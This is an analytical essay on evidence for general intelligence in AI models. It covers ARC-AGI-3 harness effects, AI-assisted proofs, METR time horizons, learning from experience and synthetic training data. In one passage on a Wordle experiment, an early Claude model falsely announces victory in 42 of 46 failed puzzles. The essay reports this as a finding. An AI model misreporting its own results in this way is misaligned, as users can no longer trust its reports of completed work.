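GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. So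 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn, with less and less evidence of what it had already tried.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises older material. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The spring models' failures to build on what they had learned may therefore have been partly due to forgetting, although ARC Prize had attributed them to the models themselves.

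ARC Prize's adapter for OpenAI's models makes the same two changes. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The costs are for the whole set of semi-private games, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
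|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The bottom row is odd because discarding private reasoning should have little effect on a model set to do none. Compaction may explain some of that difference, but ARC Prize did not test the two changes separately.

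In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra, which many people compared with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but the title goes too far, because both the model and the harness made a large difference. In the standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol. With its reasoning preserved, Sol reached only 38.3%, even though it played public games that are easier than the ones Astra played.

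Which score is fairer depends on what we want to measure. The adapter is closer to the conditions in which the human testers played, because people keep their memories from one move to the next. The standard harness also tests whether a model can write notes good enough to continue from, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rules out harnesses designed for the test or containing knowledge of its format.

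A specially designed harness can greatly improve a model's performance. Zeng and colleagues' Schema makes a model write the rules of a game as a computer program. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction is wrong. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. Without the step that stops failed plans, another model playing the symbol game continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to a used refuelling station and ran out of energy.

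Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments if the harness lets them apply what they know. The ARC Prize Foundation is wary of such results because a harness can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Schema's results on ARC-AGI-3 cover only public games, so the same concern applies to them. But Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it.

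### Fewer actions than people, at a higher price

In ARC-AGI-3's games, Astra at maximum effort with the provider adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. It found instead that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

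This is the strongest result so far for the evidence claim, because it concerns learning efficiency as well as breadth. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat. Astra's notes also suggest it understood the games. It invented a compact notation for object positions, the effects of controls and the order of its planned moves.

The comparison favours models in some ways. A model can reason at length between moves without lowering its score, while the human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a bonus for finishing it, not for using few actions. The action count also leaves out what a model learned in training. People bring a lifetime of experience to the test too, but a leading model has read far more than any person could. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how efficiently a model learns a new game after training, which is only part of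 how efficiently it learns overall.

Astra cost much more than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Most of that pays for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Prices for a given level of AI performance can fall quickly, so the gap is a better measure of usefulness in 2026 than of intelligence.

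### Whether models have practised on similar games

As with the earlier puzzles, developers could train a model on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation warned about this when it released the test. It gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones, which makes training on copies of the public games much less useful. But a model could still learn habits that help in almost any such game, such as trying every key once and checking what moves.

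It is not clear whether this has happened. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not discuss how OpenAI trained it. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ends before the games' release have scored at most 30% in the standard harness. Later models have scored much higher, but they are also better at most other tasks, so the improvement may not come from having seen the games in training.

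DiG-bench, a related test, uses games made of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, so practice with coloured grids should be of limited use. At maximum effort and with only a basic harness, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games. Its skill evidently extends beyond coloured grids, although the task is still similar because it involves discovering hidden rules.

The 2026 contest provides a reason for caution, because preparing a system for this one contest can evidently produce a high score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry based on a freely available model that Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents tested theories about each game in short bursts of moves and recorded confirmed and rejected rules in files. The entry scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for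 ARC-AGI-3, and the contest winner reached 72.56% on the private games. Both sets of games differ from the set used for companies' models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. It had said in March that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, mainly because the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite goal, and the game registers when the player reaches it. Few jobs are like this. A manager trying to improve a team's morale, for example, has no fixed rules to discover and may not know for months whether anything worked.

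The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus reached a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the system impressive and welcomes its use of symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long recommended. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The ARC Prize Foundation describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and humans, and it openly replaces them as that gap changes. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Replacing tests this way is reasonable, but it means that failing the newest one is weak evidence against general intelligence. In April 2026, the Foundation still described ARC-AGI-3 as the only unsolved general test of its kind, and five months later Astra had solved almost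 all of it with the adapter.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Research mathematics has little in common with these games. It requires a lot of prior knowledge, and the number of attempts a proof takes doesn't matter. But in both, the model cannot have seen the answer. Problems with known answers are no longer useful for comparing the best models, since GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions.

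The closest thing to a zero-shot test of mathematical research is a set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month.

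In most cases, then, the model had no existing solution to imitate and nobody guiding it towards one. It made progress on about 9% of the problems, none of which a person had solved before. The figure is hard to interpret more exactly because it includes partial progress and because open problems vary enormously in difficulty. Generations of mathematicians have failed to solve some of them, while others remain open mainly because few people have tried. A single prompt can also start a very long computation, so the model may have done much more work than the prompt suggests.

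It was also zero-shot only in a limited sense. The model had no training on solutions to these problems, but leading models get a great deal of training in proving things. The release is good evidence that this training carries over to new problems across mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how the model would do at kinds of work for which it has had no such training.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was a much greater mathematical achievement but a less direct test of zero-shot ability. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million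 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

An expert chose the problem and guided the approach, so the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. We can't tell whether Claude would have found the same route from a one-line request, but Alpöge's account suggests that Claude did more than fill in the details of a finished plan.

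OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 AI agents that worked for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human idea, which would still be remarkable but would be weaker evidence that models can find an approach by themselves.

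### What new proofs rule out and leave open

A model that proves an open problem usually can't be recalling the answer. Obscure problems occasionally turn out to have a forgotten published solution, but that couldn't explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the doubts that contamination raises about exam scores wouldn't apply to such a proof.

The model could still have combined techniques that it already knew. Someone working on prime numbers may never have read about a useful method from another field, whereas a model trained on most published mathematics was probably trained on both. Most human proofs also combine existing techniques, so this is hardly a reason to dismiss the results. But it leaves open whether models can invent the kind of new concept that starts a field. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks AI can work exhaustively through open problems once they are formalised.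 In mathematics, people had already decided which questions were worth asking and stated them exactly.

Another possibility is that the models are strong mainly on tasks whose results can be checked. Formal proofs are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check them automatically, and a model can use the same program to discard failed attempts at a new problem. In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate work in a field if the base model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets these conditions better than most fields do.

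ARC-AGI-3 only partly addresses this concern. Its games require little knowledge, so success is hard to attribute to wide reading, but they also give clear feedback, because a player who completes a level moves on to the next. Strong results on both tests are therefore compatible with Marcus's suspicion that Astra does best where answers can be checked. Testing that suspicion requires tasks in which success is harder to recognize, such as giving advice or running a business.

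## Where general-purpose models remain unreliable or unable to learn

Models that finish unfamiliar games and prove open conjectures still get some very easy questions wrong. They also become less reliable as tasks get longer, and they retain nothing from a task after it ends unless something records the lessons. These weaknesses affect whether zero-shot ability is good evidence of progress toward general intelligence, because we normally expect someone who can do hard things to manage easy ones and to improve with practice.

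### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, without examples or tools. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model is right on one try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The table gives both rates, in percent, for the five best models and two of Anthropic's.

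| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16, maths and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |

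The five best models average about 86% on the stricter measure. Opus 5.5's score is low partly because it refused in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered the score by 4.4 points.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but mostly fail to use it consistently. Their evidence is that the best models got at least one of the 16 answers right in practically every family. That standard is easy to meet, and the conclusion doesn't fit GPT-6.2 Astra well. Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when one success in four tries was enough, so almost all its errors come from about 11 questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall comes from questions that a model fails every time, and the rest from questions it fails only sometimes.

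Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate, but a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases.

Extra reasoning does little to fix such mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for maths and symbols rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, probably because a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts, however carefully. In another 8% of wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, they gave the usual answer to a well-known riddle after researchers had changed a key detail. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it treated a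 new game as Breakout.

People make mistakes too. Those who tried the original questions got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models' scores on one try. People are also inconsistent. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 people answered questions such as where Chicago is relative to Ali, who was facing it and then turned right. When they retried the questions they had got wrong, their answers were only moderately consistent with their first ones.

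The choice of questions affects both the model scores and the human score. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once, so the model scores describe performance on known weak spots rather than everyday requests. They also kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved, which raises the human score. The human score was 80.3% before this and other filtering. Nobody measured how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

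However, the reply does not explain why people and models fail at different things. On the full set of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on maths and symbols (76%), while the reverse was true for the models. We can safely assume that a person who solves hard logic puzzles can count mugs, but we can't assume this of a model. This supports Perez-Cruz and Shin's doubts about exam results, at least where pictures are involved.

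### How small errors compound

Even a 2% error rate matters in a job with many steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 50-step job correctly only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To succeed 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that nobody corrects them, and both assumptions are often wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on the easy questions were independent, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it does so 92.4% of the time because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. This mostly helps a company that wants to automate the same routine every day, because the process will tend to break in the same place and someone can check that place. It helps less with a job whose 50 steps are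 different each time.

An agent can also notice and repair its mistakes, which can matter as much on long tasks as avoiding them. If it corrects half of its errors in the example above, its chance of finishing rises from 36% to about 60%. If it corrects nine in ten, its chance rises to about 90%.

Perez-Cruz and Shin asked an early 2025 version of Claude that could operate a computer to play Wordle, a newspaper game that gives the player six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, coloured tiles show which letters are right. Claude found the website, dismissed the privacy notices and clicked again when a button did not respond. But it solved only 17 of 63 puzzles, and it announced that it had won in 42 of the 46 it failed to solve.

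Claude sometimes misread the colours of the tiles, but its more damaging mistake was failing to delete a word the game had rejected. In one puzzle, it typed WALK, which is a letter short, and then started on MASH without clearing the line. The row filled up as WALKM, the game ignored everything typed after that, and Claude kept proposing words until it claimed to have won with HAPPY. The word puzzle itself was only part of the difficulty, since the chatbot version of Claude did better, solving 34 of the 63 puzzles, when the researchers gave it more detailed instructions and a clean screenshot of the board after each guess.

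Computer use has improved since then. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended a measure of task length, explained below, from programming to other activities, including computer use and self-driving. It found exponential improvement in these areas too, though the length of task that models could handle differed greatly between them.

Models still seldom admit that they don't know an answer. In Humanity's First Exam, they declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. Anthropic's models at least expressed some doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Humanity's First Exam did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures do not show which company's models judge their own reliability best.

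### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is

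probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon (h) of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures give a k, the steepness of the success curve, of about 0.81. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

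A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon implies about even odds of success on two-hour tasks overall, but the odds vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with the easy questions, many of its failures were tied to particular tasks.

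Horizons have grown very quickly. The 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then the measurements had become very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) had acknowledged this shortage in January, and its results page later carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

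*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update of 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If Astra completes 40-hour tasks 50% of the time, and the ratio between the task lengths it completes 50% and 80% of the time is the same as for GPT-5, it would complete tasks of about seven hours 80% of the time.

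The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons and their doubling time to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people, which would also affect the doubling time.

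Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

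### Work that a program cannot grade

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most jobs have neither and also depend on knowledge of colleagues, customers and earlier decisions. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

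The gap between benchmark performance and ordinary work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses other benchmark scores to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times the equivalent figure for OpenAI's internal research work, which would be about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement, and it is almost four times the seven hours that GPT-5's ratio suggests for Astra, so such conversions are very uncertain. But even a seven-hour benchmark horizon would be about 35 times the one from real work.

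The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

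These results give some support to the suspicion that models are strongest where a program can check the answer. But they come from a few tasks at two research organisations, whose employees are demanding judges of this kind of work. A model that falls short of an employee's standard can also still save the employee time. Even so, AI research involves a good deal of designing tests and choosing directions, so a weakness in those skills matters more to the acceleration claim than a weakness in counting mugs.

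### Learning on the job

Because a language model's weights are fixed, it starts every job with the same knowledge by default and can repeat a mistake that someone corrected the day before. A new employee, by contrast, makes fewer mistakes in the second week than in the first.

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two possible remedies with the expression P(y | C, θ), the probability of an output y given the context C and the weights θ. A developer can change θ by training the model further on its experience, or the software can change C by adding notes, instructions or saved programs to what the model receives. Current products mostly change C, because this is quick to do and easy to undo. Further training risks damaging abilities the model already has. One set of weights also usually serves many customers, who would not want the model to absorb each other's private information.

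Long prompts and memory files compensate for much of the forgetting. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI preserved its reasoning between moves. But a note helps only if the model identified the right lesson and the software supplies the note at the right time. Some skills, such as playing chess, are also hard to write down, so a person who has only read excellent notes still plays worse than one who has practised.

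Zhou and colleagues tested how well agents learn from a little experience of office work in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each of their 24 groups of tasks is set in an invented company with its own rules, such as when an invoice expires or which customers are blacklisted. No model could know these rules from pretraining. An agent works through five practice tasks that each involve some of the rules, and writes what it has learned into files. It then does five new tasks that combine the rules in different ways.

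Writing such files raised accuracy by up to 16.44 percentage points. A fully informed agent reached 91.6%, far higher than any agent that had to learn from the practice tasks. The agents could evidently apply rules they already had, but found it harder to work them out from a few cases.

Agents improved most reliably when they saw the correct answers to the practice tasks, but their notes were then so specific to one company that they sometimes hurt performance elsewhere. Notes from agents that saw only their own scores carried over better. A very simple note-writing method worked well, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the gain depends on the underlying model's ability. If so, agents should get better at this kind of learning as models improve, even without a new method.

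The numbers partly reflect how the researchers chose their tasks. They kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent scored roughly 40% to 60% without practice, gained about 10 to 30 points from it, and ended up below 80%. This selection made a moderate gain and a large remaining gap likely. Zhou and colleagues also note that there are many techniques for this kind of learning, but methods of testing them are less mature.

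A test like this does not cover learning over months, during which an employee may come to understand a business in ways that no file records. Developers can train some lessons into their next model, but that takes much longer than correcting a colleague, and the next model is unlikely to include one company's invoice rules. A model that cannot accumulate experience can still handle a wide range of tasks, so this limit matters more if general intelligence is defined by learning than if it is defined by range.

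### How much data models need

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to the amount of data that models require. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports Bach's view that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. It would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason better despite having read far less.

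Language models are trained on far more text than people read. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or nearly 7 billion words at six bytes per word. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 150 years to finish it, and later models were trained on far more.

There are good replies to the objection that models need more words than people do to learn. People start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, which a word count leaves out. A model also learns far more languages and subjects than any person could. Once trained, the best models need fewer actions than people to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3.

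Bach's objection is strongest under Chollet's definition, if pretraining counts as experience. It is weaker against the acceleration claim, because a developer pays for pretraining once and can then run the same weights millions of times. It would matter to that claim if developers ran short of useful data in areas where models are still weak.

### Acting in the physical world

Zero-shot ability is hard to achieve in robots because people rarely write down how they move their hands. A recipe may include the step "crack an egg", but not how hard to grip it. A model trained on web text can therefore learn what an instruction means without learning the movements needed to carry it out.

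Developers have tried to fill the gap by fine-tuning pretrained models on recordings of robots at work, so that the model outputs movements the same way it outputs words. Google DeepMind's RT-2 did this in 2023. When someone asked it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur from the objects on the table, a connection that had to come from its web training. But that training did not give it physical skills beyond those in its robot data. RT-2 is better evidence of how this kind of transfer works than of what robots can do in 2026.

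A robot also has to see where things are, and Humanity's First Exam provides a recent measurement of this ability. On its spatial questions, such as which object is in front of another, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 90.1% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 74.3%. Most of these questions use still images, so they don't test grip, balance or timing. Mistakes can also do more harm in a kitchen than in a code editor, because a programming agent can rerun its tests after a failure but a robot can't undo dropping a glass.

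How much weakness at physical tasks counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues' "competent" level concerns cognitive tasks, so a model could reach it without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, much of which is manual.

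## How one model's abilities are used to train the next

Preparing data used to take up much of the human labour in training a language model. People picked good web pages, wrote example answers and ranked a model's replies, and each new kind of training set needed new workers and new guidelines. A model that can follow a written description can do most of this work, and this is the most direct way zero-shot ability speeds up AI development. Some of the work requires a capable model, but a very small one can do other parts.

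### Choosing web pages

GPT-2's developers relied on Reddit users' votes to find pages worth reading. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes using a language model instead. The researchers prompted Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using a written rubric. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and its third for introducing key concepts from school curricula. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the same prompt, adding only the page's language.

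The full collection had 15 trillion tokens, far too many for such a large model to score. So the researchers trained a small classifier to predict its scores, ran it on the whole collection in 6,000 GPU hours, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%, which they called FineWeb-Edu.

They then compared models with 1.71 billion weights, each trained on 350 billion tokens. Training on the filtered text raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, from 46% to 57%. These gains are large for a change in data alone, but both tests measure the kind of knowledge that the rubric favours. The filter also removed a disproportionate share of pages about business, entertainment and travel.

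The classifier also learns its teacher's mistakes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their content. Three classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, let through 5% to just over 7% of the rewritten pages after scoring the originals 2 or lower. When people applied the same rubric to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's, so part of the error came from the teacher. The typical gap is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. Even a small set of human ratings can reveal such a bias before the classifier processes billions of pages.

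### Writing instructions and rewriting the web

FLAN and InstructGPT needed existing datasets or contractors' answers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training examples, starting from 175 tasks they wrote themselves. In each round, they gave GPT-3 eight instructions, two from its own earlier output, and it wrote new ones. It then wrote an input and an answer for each, while a filter discarded instructions that overlapped heavily with existing ones. This produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. The prompts given to GPT-3 were few-shot because it could hardly follow plain instructions at the time.

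In a sample of 200 examples generated by GPT-3, only 54% were valid in every respect. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early version of InstructGPT, trained on answers written by people, scored 40.8. GPT-3 can't have learned many new facts from its own, often flawed, answers. It more likely learned what a response looks like, since before this training it usually wrote irrelevant text and failed to stop at the right point. This fits OpenAI's view that instruction training mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

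Developers now also use models to rewrite pretraining text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote web pages in four formats and trained models with 1.2 billion weights on each. The table shows average scores on 12 tests. The same kind of model scored 11.82 when trained on the original high-quality pages and 13.77 when trained on the best existing web collection.

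| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the rewritten text resembling the tests. Models trained on rewritten text did worse on two tests of common sense than those trained on the web collection.

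More surprisingly, using a larger model to do the rewriting did not produce better training text. Text from a model with 1 billion weights gave a score of 15.31, compared with 14.76 for text from a 27-billion-weight model of the same family. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, likewise found no consistent benefit from rewriting models with more than about 8 billion weights. If better models don't produce better rewritten text, rewriting can't help each generation improve the next one faster, which limits its support for the acceleration claim.

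Adding rewritten text can still speed up training considerably. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights each. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. But the ordinary text was unfiltered, so good filtering might have produced some of that speed-up.

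### Loss of variety

Researchers have worried that training on model output will make models worse over time, a problem known as model collapse. A model tends to reproduce common patterns and miss rare ones, so if each generation learns from the previous one's text, the rare patterns could gradually disappear.

Kang and colleagues found mixed evidence for model collapse, the theory that models get worse when they are trained on model output. Training on rewritten web text caused no decline, but training on mixtures containing "textbooks" that a model had composed from keywords or outlines produced the pattern the theory predicts. They tested only one generation of training on model output, so a slower decline over many generations remains possible.

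Variety in generated training text can matter more than accuracy. When Niklaus and colleagues asked a small Qwen 3 model for maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:", while outputs from SmolLM2, a model of similar size, had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, Qwen 3 always included a complete solution, while SmolLM2 did so 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, averaging 16.55 over the four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. SmolLM2's training had also included rewriting, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

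The main remedies are to base each synthetic text on a real document and to keep original text in the mixture. The best proportion of rewritten text is unclear. Kang and colleagues favour about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80%. The two studies used different web data and tests.

### Grading answers against written principles

InstructGPT's reward model learned from contractors' rankings. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgments about harm with a model's judgments, based on roughly ten written principles. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. They repeated this several times and fine-tuned a model on the final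 versions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a model chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. Developers could also change the training goal by editing a principle, without collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

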